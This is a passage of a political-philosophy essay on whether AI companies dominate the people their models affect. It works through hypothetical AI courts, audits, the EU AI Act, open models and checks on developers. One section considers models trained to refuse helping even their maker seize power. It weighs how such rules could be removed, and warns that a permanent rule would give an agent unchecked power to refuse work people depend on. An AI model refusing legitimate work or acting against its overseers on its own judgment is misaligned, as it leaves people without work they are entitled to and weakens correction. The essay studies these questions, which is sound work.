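The count leaves out several differences between Orrin and a judge. A judge with a grudge against tenants could harm 50 people a year, but a lawyer could compare her record with her colleagues' and another judge could reverse her rulings. Orrin can change all 10,000 results at once, leaving no untouched cases for comparison. Orrin could also in effect change the law by changing how the model reads a vague phrase in it, which no single small claims judge can do. On the other hand, one company may be easier to watch than 200 judges. An inspector who could examine the model and see every change to its instructions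 might know more about how it reaches its rulings than anyone has ever known about how the judges reach theirs.

Courts might well compromise by having a model research and draft rulings while a judge decides. This may improve the rulings, but the judge keeps her discretion, and the benefit that Sparks and Jayaram describe comes from taking discretion away from officials. The judge can still rule against Ruth out of dislike. Orrin can now also influence the ruling through the draft, so unless he and the judge check each other, Ruth has to worry about both of them.

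Sparks and Jayaram have a reservation about automation. They suspect that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence was perfectly just, and they say this is because nobody can blame a machine. A judge evaluates a person who can resent her in return, and she may feel it. They think this may be part of living together as equals. People can still blame the machine's designer, who is further away and can more easily claim not to have foreseen the result. Ruth can be angry with a judge who ignored her photographs, but if a model gave them no weight, she would first have to find out whether anybody had intended that.

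## Which checks remove the power and which only restrain its use

Whether or not anybody at Orrin meant to ignore Ruth's photographs, she would want to know that nobody could do so on purpose next time. Orrin's chief executive might promise her that it will never happen, and he may be trustworthy, but republicans would ask what protects her if he changes his mind.

In 2012, Pettit required the people's influence over government to work "independently of the willingness of government to go along", as quoted in the political philosopher Daniel Guillery's *Domination and enforcement*. It must also work whether or not anybody else wants the government to go along. By the same standard, a check removes a company's power to interfere only if it holds whatever the company wants, so that an attempt would fail or be heavily penalized. A measure that only makes the attempt unlikely may be very welcome,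 but the company still has the power to interfere.

Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have compared the power of big technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table, as Maas (2025) notes in *Freedom in the Digital Age*. The gun's owner can promise never to touch it, which may make everyone in the room safer. But if somebody else locks the gun in a cabinet and keeps the key, the others are safe from the owner even when he loses his temper. (They then have to think about whoever has the key.)

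### Protection, regulation and resources

In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit (1996) lists three ways to reduce one party's power over another. A society can protect the weaker party against the stronger party's resources, regulate how the stronger party uses those resources, or give the weaker party new resources. Hamilton applies this passage to AI.

Some applicants can find work only through the hiring agency Fenwick and its supplier Calder. Parliament could protect them by making it a crime to tamper with a shortlist. It could require the two companies to publish their criteria and show every change to an inspector. It could also give applicants free lawyers, or an income that lets them wait for another job.

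A check does not remove power if the stronger party can reverse it. Hamilton credits social media companies with giving users some "antipower" through "Not Interested" buttons, and Apple with letting its users ask apps not to track them. But a company that adds a button can later remove it or ignore what people click. Apple's tool is a better check on other companies' apps than on Apple. Users would have antipower against the company if a law required the button and a court enforced the law.

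Maas similarly warns against looking for the remedy in the AI system alone. A developer that makes its system explain its decisions, or that consults affected people when it chooses, is still as free as before to decide what happens to those people.

### Would good people need a state?

In his 2026 paper, Pettit argues that law is necessary and sufficient to stop citizens from dominating one another. It is necessary because the goodwill of the powerful is never enough, and sufficient because a law that restrains them makes other people undominated whether or not anyone notices, much as antibodies make a person immune to a disease even if she doesn't know she has them.

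Pettit allows that social norms can sometimes keep the rich from using their power, so law is not necessary in every case. And because a statute that no official would enforce gives no protection, law is sufficient only with working courts, police and inspectors behind it.

Pettit adds that people can complain about lacking a protection without blaming anyone. A demand for outside control of an AI company would be just as reasonable if its managers were perfectly good people, though the company might take it as an accusation.

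Pettit rejects James Madison's view that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He argues that even in a stateless society of morally perfect people, the weak would depend on the goodwill of the strong. The strong would never harm them, but only because they kept choosing not to. A state that stood ready to punish interference would take that choice away, even if it never punished anybody.

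Guillery sides with Madison. A state able to control every strong person and company in such a society would be the strongest agent of all, and no single citizen could control it. If it decided to persecute her, she could stop it only with the help of a great many others. In the stateless society, those same people would have helped her against a strong neighbour, and they could have planned this in advance. So the state gives her no protection that she lacked before.

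The argument seems right about angels. But Guillery does not want to abolish the state, and accepts that real people may need one because they are not morally perfect. A company therefore can't use the argument to escape regulation by citing its good intentions. It would have to show that its managers were morally perfect and that their successors would be too.

The argument exposes a difficulty in the republican standard. If every check ultimately depends on people willing to enforce it, no check would survive if everyone turned against it. But one can still apply the standard to one party at a time by asking who could undo a check if they alone changed their minds, and how hard it would be. A law that two hundred legislators would have to repeal in public restrains a chief executive far better than a policy she can quickly delete on her own.

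### Company promises

A company that promises never to favour a candidate in an election can drop the promise or quietly break it, risking only bad press and perhaps some resignations. Managers change their minds, as OpenAI's did about Cursor, and although that change helped the customer, a later one might not.

A promise becomes a check when someone else can enforce it. A court, for example, could presumably have enforced the notice period in Cursor's contract. Companies sometimes appoint their own judges instead. Hamilton recounts that Facebook created what some people called a "Supreme Court" to help it set the limits of acceptable speech. Such a body restrains a company only to the extent that the managers can't dismiss its members, cut its budget or ignore its rulings.

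Pettit sees a similar weakness in Kolodny's account of how officials can avoid being the superiors of other citizens. Kolodny holds that officials should, among other things, use their power only for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens for how they use it. Pettit points out that these could be either constraints that a constitution imposes on officials or ideals that officials ought to live up to. If an AI company adopted them as ideals, its customers might be treated much better but would still depend on the company as much as before.

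### A model that would refuse its maker

Some developers publish rules requiring their models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer, seize power. These rules are more promising than ordinary policies because they could partly replace the check provided by soldiers and clerks who might disobey an order. For example, a finance minister with a grudge against three newspaper owners would again need human inspectors if her AI system refused to open tax audits against them.

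Suppose Calder trains its model to follow such a rule, and its chief executive later orders the model to silence the press. The model refuses, but she could still have it retrained without the rule, use an older model that never had it, or split the job into tasks that each look harmless. How well the rule protects journalists depends on how difficult and risky these options are.

The rule is little better than a promise if she can remove it alone over a weekend, but if removing it takes twenty engineers and six weeks, she can no longer act on a whim, because she needs the engineers to conspire with her. If AI systems have taken over the engineers' work, the journalists' safety depends on whether those systems would also refuse to help her, and on who can retrain them.

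If the rule were permanent, so that nobody could ever retrain the model, nobody could correct the model when it judged badly. It has to distinguish wrongful attempts to gain power from legitimate ones, such as running for office. It might have to judge whether a state of emergency was lawful, or whether a merger gave one company too much control. If the model is an agent, it would then have an unchecked power to refuse work on which people depend, which is close to Sparrow's worry about friendly machines. If it isn't, people would have to live with the choices of whoever trained it, perhaps decades earlier.

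Under a better arrangement, nobody could change the rule alone. Calder could propose a change, an outside body would have to approve it, and it would take effect only after a public delay of, say, sixty days. The computers that run the model would reject any version without that body's digital signature.

This arrangement fails if Calder has enough control over the computers to switch off the signature check, or if it appoints the outside body. A thief who copied the model could also retrain it elsewhere. The outside body could block urgent corrections, so someone would need the power to overrule it. But if the arrangement worked, the model's refusal would protect journalists even from a chief executive determined to get round it, and people could still correct the model's mistakes.

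### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as one page long. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

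Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor is to assess it, and an independent board committee is to oversee them all.

Nobody can make a company stay in the AI safety accord that six companies signed with Trump, although a company that left would look bad and might provoke Congress into passing a law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump calls it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Each company therefore appears free to choose its auditor, decide what the auditor tests and hire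 a different one next year.

A more serious limit is that the auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a sensible test for a model that might break into other people's computers by itself, but a poor one for a developer with bad intentions. If Calder's chief executive secretly trained a model to obey her personally, the model would be working as she intended. To protect people from the company, an auditor would have to find out what its managers *could* make the model do and who could stop them.

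The board committee could ask for such an audit. But a founder who has kept most of the votes can usually replace the board.

The accord also has the six companies meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings may spread good practice, but they also give these powerful companies a chance to become good at acting together. The meetings would be less worrying if an outsider had the right to attend and publish the minutes.

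The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law would stop companies from withdrawing, but one that only copied the accord would barely address a developer that deliberately misused its own models.

### Evaluators, fines and annual audits

An outside evaluator who works inside a laboratory can see far more than one who tests the finished product. She might notice that somebody changed a model's instructions on Friday and changed them back on Monday, but noticing the change doesn't let her stop it. If the company invited her, it can ask her to leave, and if it pays her, she has a reason not to annoy it. She becomes a check on the company when somebody else pays her, the company can't dismiss her, and she can report what she finds to a body with the power to act.

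The European Commission is such a body. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

A fine on its own may leave much of a company's power intact. Suppose that Calder has a turnover of €40 billion, so that the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If Calder slants its assistant before an election and has a 1-in-10 chance of being caught, the expected fine is

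0.1 × €1.2 billion = €120 million

A company that thought a friendly government was worth €500 million might take that risk. In general, a fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company hopes to gain, leaving aside any fear its managers have of scandal or prison. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is a stronger check, because Calder can't pay to keep the model on sale.

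Calder couldn't undo either power by itself. To repeal them, European legislators would have to amend the Act in public, with the agreement of many governments. The Commission could more easily enforce the Act weakly, for example because a foreign government had threatened trade penalties. Europeans would then still have the law but would depend on the Commission's willingness to use it. They would depend on the Commission less if the people affected could go to court when it did nothing.

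Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. AI developers could not cancel the requirement themselves, but the state legislature could repeal it and Congress could override it. If auditors examine a model for two weeks a year, a developer could use a slanted version during the other fifty, so the auditors would need complete records of every version and instruction, stored where the developer couldn't edit them. A developer who slanted a model in October would then have to expect an auditor to find out the following spring. That might deter the developer, but the discovery would come too late to help a candidate who had lost in November.

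### Open models and public ownership

When a developer publishes an open model, anybody with enough computing power can download and run it without the developer's permission. Nobody can undo the release once people have copies. An open model is therefore a strong check on a supplier that might cut people off, and an example of Pettit's strategy of giving the weak resources of their own. A party that ran its campaign on an open model would have much less to fear from three suppliers that might all refuse it.

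Open models give only limited protection. The developer can stop releasing new versions, and an old model may soon be much weaker than the ones opponents rent. Most people lack the chips to run a large model, so they may end up depending on a company that rents out computers instead of on the developer. Open models also do little for people whose lives depend on what others run. For example, being able to download a model doesn't help Ruth if the court uses Orrin's.

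Open release also lets anyone retrain the model to remove its rules, including a rule against helping people seize power. Guillery suggests that domination may trouble us mainly when it is one-sided, because if everybody had the same power over everybody else, nobody's status would be inferior. Open models would not make power equal in this way, since people with more chips could do much more with the same model. Even if power were equal, many people would reasonably prefer a world in which nobody could hack their neighbours' bank accounts to one in which everybody could.

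Rival suppliers, open or closed, are a check only while they remain rivals. Two companies can merge unless a competition authority stops them.

Maas suggests exploring other ways of owning AI. If a country nationalised Calder, the shareholders and the founder would lose their power, and citizens could vote out the people in charge. But a minister who could tell Calder what its models should say about her opponents would be more dangerous than most chief executives, because she would also have influence over the police and the tax office. The government would also own the company that its inspectors were supposed to supervise.

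Public ownership would do better if the minister couldn't give such orders. Parliament could hand Calder to a trust with fixed purposes, trustees chosen by several bodies, and accounts open to everyone. The trust would still need outside inspectors, as the old company did, but the change of ownership would remove the private owner's claim to decide what the models are for.

### A government strong enough to check AI companies

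Most of the stronger checks give power to a government, which could then use the companies it controls for its own ends. Pettit describes the general problem as "guarding against that guardian".

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 shows how the problem could arise. It encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access would give officials time to secure the country's computers against a model that was good at hacking, but it might also give them time to learn how to use the model themselves.

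The White House order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, commits the United States both to protecting its information systems and to cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy, but notes that both documents also claim to seek faster adoption of advanced AI. Having both aims is not sinister in itself, but it means that the officials who review a model for danger may work for a government that wants to use it.

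Outsiders also had trouble seeing how the review worked. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind it. They objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to models. The process is voluntary, but a company that hopes to sell to the government may find it hard to refuse.

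A president can also undo such a policy about as easily as make it. Klare recalls that soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. Crowell & Moring sees the September accord as a move away from the scrutiny Trump had ordered in June. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy so that America keeps leading the world in AI. The same officials are to report on AI's risks within 120 days, so they would have to judge the dangers of a technology they were also promoting.

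The traditional republican answer is what Pettit calls a mixed constitution, which divides authority among bodies that check one another. Pettit does not design one for AI, but his principle suggests something like this:

| Body | What it would do | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Make general rules for developers and for officials who use AI | Decide the case of a particular company |
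| Inspectors | Examine models and records, publish findings, halt a model for a few days | Change a model, use it for other work, or prolong the halt |
| Courts | Decide whether to prolong a halt or order a repair | Begin a case without a complaint |
| Companies | Train and run models | Choose their inspectors or edit the records |
| Police, army and other agencies | Use models for the tasks that the law allows | Inspect their own systems |

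Suppose a president wanted Calder's assistant to slander her opponent. She couldn't order the inspectors to change it, because they would have no means of doing so. If she pressed them to halt the assistant until Calder gave in, the halt would lapse within days unless a judge agreed to extend it. Both Calder and the opponent could complain to the court. The inspectors would have to publish their reasons, though they could withhold details that would help hackers.

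Such a division makes abuse less likely. If an abuse needs the cooperation of three bodies, and there is a 1-in-10 chance that each would go along, the chance that all three would is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

but only if they decide independently. If one president appointed the heads of all three, or if all three relied on the same company's model to understand the evidence, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

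Guillery objects that dividing power in this way changes only how likely a state is to *want* to persecute somebody. If enough officials wanted to, they could still do it together, because they already have ways of coordinating that a crowd of strangers lacks. The objection is correct about the state as a whole, but an official who could once have ruined a company or a candidate alone no longer can, however much she wants to. The republican standard is therefore satisfied in her case.

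In Pettit's account, people are protected against the state as a whole if they are ready to resist and the government would back down. AI could weaken both conditions if the government no longer needed people to carry out its orders. A legislature could respond by letting only human officials do certain tasks, such as making arrests, freezing election results and shutting down a newspaper's computers. The work would be somewhat slower and less accurate, but a government that wanted to do these things unlawfully would again have to find many people willing to help.

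## Whether fair outcomes can make up for domination

Keeping human officials in charge of arrests and election results would make both somewhat slower and less accurate. Many people would find that unacceptable if an AI system did the work better and the company behind it had never misused the system. They might tell a worried republican that the company's power hardly matters, because the results are fair.

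People who say that good results make up for domination could mean that the results *cancel* it, so that nobody is under the company's power any more. Or they could mean that the results *outweigh* it, so that the domination remains but is worth putting up with. Someone who rejects both claims thinks that no results, however good, could justify leaving people under the company's power.

### Why good results can't cancel domination

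Suppose Orrin's model now decides every deposit claim in Ruth's country and gets more of them right than the judges did. Orrin could change any ruling unnoticed but never has. Better rulings don't change the fact that Orrin has the means to interfere, knows that it has them, and has nobody to stop it. In Pettit's terms, people in this position have latitude but not liberty.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit rejects a similar defence of states, which holds that a state may rule its citizens because it benefits them, or because its officials are expert, virtuous and equally responsive to everyone. He replies that the argument from benefits would make any benevolent despot who set up just and efficient laws a legitimate ruler, which republicans have long thought absurd. Algernon Sidney wrote in the seventeenth century that even a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the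 world" is a slave. Orrin could appeal to both benefits and merit, since its model makes fewer mistakes and its staff may be knowledgeable and kind, but litigants would still be in its power.

Pettit defines domination as a power, so using that power well can't make it disappear. But somebody who cares only about results can accept this definition and still conclude that domination is harmless when the results are good.

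The German philosopher Rainer Forst defines domination differently. For Forst (2013), in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination*, people are dominated when they are subject to actions, norms or institutions without adequate justification. Forst thinks the people affected must be able to demand reasons and judge for themselves, in discussion with others, whether those reasons are adequate. Orrin therefore can't meet this standard just by judging its own record to be excellent. If litigants could examine the record, reject Orrin's reasons and have the court changed, they would no longer be dominated, but this would be because of their own power rather than Orrin's good results.

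Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, thinks he and Forst differ here only over how to use the word "arbitrary". Pettit calls a power arbitrary if it depends on the holder's will, while Forst calls it arbitrary if nobody can justify it to the people under it. Both think that a power that depends on the holder's will is unjustifiable because it puts its holder in charge.

Good results can still reduce domination indirectly. If a worker recovers unpaid wages in Orrin's court, she may have enough savings to leave a bullying employer, which reduces the employer's power over her but not Orrin's power over the court.

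Results also affect how people should treat an illegitimate power. Pettit distinguishes a state's legitimacy from the justice of the society it sets up, and accepts that an illegitimate state may create a broadly just society. People should normally obey such a state's fair laws, because the laws are fair and help people know what to expect from one another. Citizens should contest a legitimate state's laws only within the system, but they may try to replace an illegitimate regime if doing so wouldn't cause too much harm.

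Pettit writes about whole states, but one could treat Orrin's court in much the same way. A landlord who rightly loses his case should pay Ruth her £3,000, even though Orrin could have changed the ruling. But neither he nor Ruth has to limit their complaints to an appeal. They can reasonably campaign to end Orrin's control of the court while obeying its rulings.

### Which procedures have a fair outcome to weigh

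Fair results can outweigh a flaw in a procedure only if they are fair by some standard other than the procedure itself. Whether there is such a standard depends on which of the kinds of procedure Rawls distinguishes is being used.

The lottery organiser in the earlier example could swap the winning ticket but never has. The fact that the right person has won every year doesn't make up for her power, because only a fair draw makes a lottery's result fair. Citing the result to make up for a flaw in the draw therefore counts the draw's fairness twice.

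They could still cite other benefits. If her lottery costs half as much to run as any other and the savings go to a hospital, people might reasonably decide to put up with her power. But they would then be accepting a worse procedure for the sake of the hospital's funding, not for fairness.

A criminal trial is different because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a verdict can be correct even when a company controls the court. It therefore makes sense to ask how many extra correct verdicts would make the company's power worth accepting, even if people disagree about the answer.

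Courts also decide many questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a burglar should serve two years or four. A company that says its model passes better sentences must first say what makes a sentence better, and the model's record of judging guilt correctly doesn't establish that.

Theorists disagree about whether election results can be judged by a standard independent of the election itself. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that they can't, because justice and the common good consist in what citizens decide through deliberative politics. If he is right, a company that could choose the winner of an election can't defend itself by saying that the right candidate won. Others judge elections by the quality of the governments they produce, and on that view the company could offer this defence.

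Counting votes is like a trial on either view, because each candidate receives a definite number of valid votes and the count can get that number wrong. Suppose hand counting loses 500 ballots in every million, while a private firm loses only 10 but could void any ballot it liked. Voters can sensibly weigh the 490 ballots saved against the firm's power. But voters who think elections have no standard beyond the votes can't also give the firm credit for a wise choice of government.

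Theorists disagree about markets in a similar way. If a fair price is whatever buyers and sellers freely agree on, a fair price can't make up for somebody's power over the bargaining. If markets exist to make people better off, the gains can count toward making up for that power. An AI purchasing agent that saved its users $10 on every printer would do them some good, even if its developer could ruin a manufacturer by sending her customers elsewhere.

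But the buyers would get the savings, while the manufacturer would be in the developer's power. Anyone who says the savings outweigh her domination is saying that one group's gain justifies another person's loss, and that needs more argument than a trade-off within one person's life. The problem is less serious for correct verdicts, because anyone might one day need an accurate court.

### Judging procedures by their results

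Some philosophers think only results can justify a procedure. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, agrees, with some qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Steven Wall and Jason Brennan have defended related views. Brennan thinks citizens can fairly object to rule by an ignorant electorate, just as a defendant could object to the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence.

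*An argument against a basic right to democratic say* outlines part of Arneson's case, which rests on the principle that only good results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives. Voters have some power over everyone else, so on this view only the good that voting does can justify a right to vote.

Arneson's principle gives AI companies less support than it may seem to. Orrin's control of a court is a power over other people's lives too, so Orrin can't justify it by owning the model. It is justified only if it produces better results than any feasible arrangement without it. If somebody could lock Orrin out and keep the rulings just as good, Orrin would have no grounds to object under this principle.

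Judging a court by its results would appeal to an innocent man facing trial. He could reasonably prefer an accurate court that a company controls to an independent one that is more likely to convict him. If he were wrongly convicted, it would be little comfort that nobody could have rigged his trial.

But people disagree about what good results are, especially in politics. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, offers a standard meant to be impartial between different ideas of justice. In practice, the standard favours political systems that promote decision-makers' knowledge and moral motivation. A company that could override an election would be a decision-maker, so the standard would give people a reason to ask about its motives before it did anything. Republicans would still object to the power of a well-informed company with excellent motives, even though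 it might do well by this standard.

People also have to know what the results are. If Orrin alone can measure its model's accuracy, the public has only Orrin's word that the new court is better than the old one. An independent body needs access to the rulings and the evidence before anyone can weigh Orrin's results against its power. So even people who care only about results need at least one check on the company.

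### Non-domination as a goal and as a constraint

Republicans disagree about whether any results could justify domination. Pettit treats non-domination as a goal, so he thinks a society should choose the institutions that minimize total domination. Others treat it as a constraint and hold that a society must not subject anyone to domination, even to reduce the total.

Suppose a country could protect 10,000 factory workers from their employers only by giving an inspector unchecked power over 50 factory owners. If non-domination is a goal, this is probably worth doing until someone finds a way to check the inspector. If non-domination is a constraint, the country has to leave the workers unprotected or find another way to help them.

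A theorist could consistently let a society accept some domination to prevent more of it, but never to gain something else, such as correct verdicts. *Republicanism and Perfectionism* (Lovett and Whitfield 2013) distinguishes theories that make non-domination absolute, through a constraint or a strict rule of priority, from theories that treat it as one important principle among several. It puts Pettit's 1997 book in the first group and a later book by Lovett in the second.

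In his reply to Forst, Pettit regards mutual respect as the most prominent good that people can give one another. It is demanding because people have to respect one another in a wide range of situations, not just when it suits them. But he accepts that other goods might sometimes trump it. Forst finds it hard to "imagine a value that could trump that right and status". Pettit answers that even a right may have to give way in a disaster, for example if killing someone were the only way to save millions of lives.

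This answer is persuasive about disasters, but few decisions about AI have stakes that high. A country that keeps its human judges will have some additional mistaken verdicts, not millions of deaths. In ordinary cases like this, the choice between a goal and a constraint makes a practical difference.

Non-domination is probably not all that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community whose rules govern the smallest details of life but are publicly known and never arbitrary. Nobody there dominates anybody, but hardly anyone would want to live there. Similarly, few people would choose an incorruptible court that got half its cases wrong.

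It is much less clear how much weight domination should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that theorists more often assume domination is unjust than explain why, probably because their standard examples are so plainly unjust. We can learn little from those examples about how bad it is to be in the power of a company that treats everyone well.

Pettit gives a practical argument for prioritising non-domination. He thinks political doctrines work best when they concentrate on a few values whose promotion also serves many other needs, and that non-domination is such a value. This is a good reason to put it at the centre of a constitution. The argument is weaker when applied to Orrin's court, where more accuracy comes with more domination, so promoting non-domination does not also promote accuracy.

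Before weighing an arrangement's benefits against the domination in it, one should ask whether the benefits depend on the domination. Critics of republicanism point out that family life is valuable even though parents have great power over their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part. The test is whether family life would be worse if parents had less arbitrary power and everything else stayed the same. Legal rights for children have reduced that power and made family life better.

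Orrin's court does badly on this test. Its accuracy comes from the model, and the court would hardly be worse if Orrin could no longer change rulings in secret. The court's benefits are therefore a reason for the country to keep the model, but not to let Orrin keep that power unless removing it would have serious drawbacks.

### Two courts at odds of 10%, 1% and zero

Suppose a country has to choose between two criminal courts. In the existing court, human judges and juries reach the wrong verdict in 10 cases out of 100. The law binds them and higher courts can overturn their decisions, so nobody can dictate a verdict. The alternative is an AI court that gets only 4 cases out of 100 wrong, but its supplier could change any verdict without anybody noticing. If the supplier interfered, it would make another 60 verdicts wrong, for a total of 64.

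If *p* is the probability that the supplier interferes, the expected number of wrong verdicts in the AI court is

4 + 60 × *p*

At a probability of 10%, this comes to 10, the same as in the human court.

| | 10% | 1% | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in the AI court | 10 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Choice on expected errors alone | A tie | AI court | AI court |
| Choice if non-domination is a goal that one may weigh against accuracy | Human court | Depends on the weight | Depends on the weight |
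| Choice if non-domination is a strict constraint | Human court | Human court | Human court |

The last column assumes that the supplier could interfere but never would. If the probability of interference were zero because somebody had locked the supplier out, the supplier would have no power over the verdicts, and all three views would favour the AI court.

Even someone who judges only by results may not be indifferent at 10%, since they have some reason to prefer the human court. It makes about ten mistakes in every hundred cases, whereas the AI court will probably make four but might make 64. The supplier could also aim false verdicts at a government's critics.

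A republican who is willing to weigh domination against accuracy needs some idea of the exchange rate. Let *d* be the number of extra wrong verdicts per 100 that she would accept in order to be rid of the supplier's power. She should choose the AI court only if

*d* < 6 − 60 × *p*

When the probability is 10%, the right-hand side is zero, so she should choose the human court if she gives any weight to domination. At 1%, she should choose the AI court if *d* is less than 5.4, and at zero, if *d* is less than 6. If she would accept two extra mistakes, she should choose the AI court whenever the probability is below about 6.7%. For somebody who treats non-domination as a strict constraint, no number of correct verdicts would justify choosing the AI court.

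Pettit doesn't offer a number like *d*, and he might think it falsely precise. But the formula fits his distinction between worrying about a power and worrying about its use. As *p* falls, so do the expected errors, but *d* falls only if the supplier's power does, for instance because interfering has become difficult or dangerous.

Someone who wanted only to reduce domination might still choose the AI court. A court that convicts more violent husbands and fraudulent employers, and convicts fewer innocent people, gives everyone better protection from one another. If the human court's mistakes left enough people exposed to private domination, switching to the AI court could reduce domination overall, despite the supplier's power.

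The result at 1% also depends on the figure being the chance that the supplier is interfering in any given year. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year that it *starts*, and that once it has started it carries on without being caught. The chance that it is interfering in year *t* is then 1 − 0.99^*t*. Over thirty years this averages about 14.1%, and the AI court's expected errors per 100 cases average

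4 + 60 × 0.141 ≈ 12.5

which is worse than the human court's 10. Arneson judges institutions by how they work over time, so on these figures he too would have reason to keep the human judges. A long period without detection makes a small yearly risk much more serious.

A country could also use the AI model but require an outside body to approve every change to it. Suppose this prevents the supplier from interfering but delays corrections to the model, so the court makes 5 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 4. Judged only by expected mistakes, requiring approval is better if the chance that the supplier would otherwise interfere exceeds 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. If that chance is 1%, leaving the supplier its power would prevent only 0.4 mistakes per 100 cases, and even if it is zero, only one.

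The disagreement between republicans and those who judge by results is then quite small. Anybody who would accept one extra mistake in 100 to be free of the supplier's power would prefer the locked court at 1%. A supplier that insisted on keeping its power could no longer claim credit for avoiding all six mistakes that the AI court avoids, because the locked court avoids five of them too.

### Being left out of the decision

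Some people would still have a complaint about the AI court even if the supplier had no power over it. The political theorist Patchen Markell argued in 2008 that non-domination is not enough, because people can also lose something when others displace them from activities they used to take part in, which he called usurpation. Gray's *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion* also treats domination and usurpation as separate complaints.

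Suppose the country adopts the locked court. No company can change a verdict, and citizens can vote to return to the old system whenever they like. But they no longer sit on juries, hear witnesses, or argue about whether a neighbour is guilty. If Markell is right, they may have lost something even though nobody dominates them. Any such loss would be the same whether the probability that the supplier would misbehave was 10%, 1% or zero.

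Kapelner argues that democracy is valuable for its own sake because it involves citizens in ruling justly together, so that each acts for the good of the others. On this view, citizens could lose something valuable even if a machine gave everyone a fair hearing, because they might have fewer chances to do anything for one another.

Forst makes a related criticism, that Pettit's institutions protect people without asking much of them. For Forst, freedom from domination includes being "an active agent of justification" in settling a society's basic arrangements. Pettit replies that his citizens aren't passive, since they share control of the laws and are naturally the ones to say whether they have good reason to fear the rich and well connected.

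That reply answers much of Forst's criticism but less of Markell's. People can control an institution by keeping the power to change it, while taking almost no part in its daily work. The citizens in this example control their court in that sense, but they no longer judge cases.

Markell's complaint needs some limit, because people gladly hand over many tasks. Few would feel displaced if a machine took over filing court papers. Giving up jury service is more plausibly a real loss, because jurors exercise public authority over fellow citizens, but many people would be relieved to avoid it.

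It also matters who would be harmed by keeping the juries. In this example, the human court makes five more mistakes in every 100 cases than the locked AI court. The jurors would benefit from taking part, but most of the harm would fall on the people whose cases were wrongly decided. A country could reduce that harm by having jurors check the model's reasoning, or by keeping juries only for cases that depend on community standards, where there may be no independently correct verdict for a machine to reach more often.
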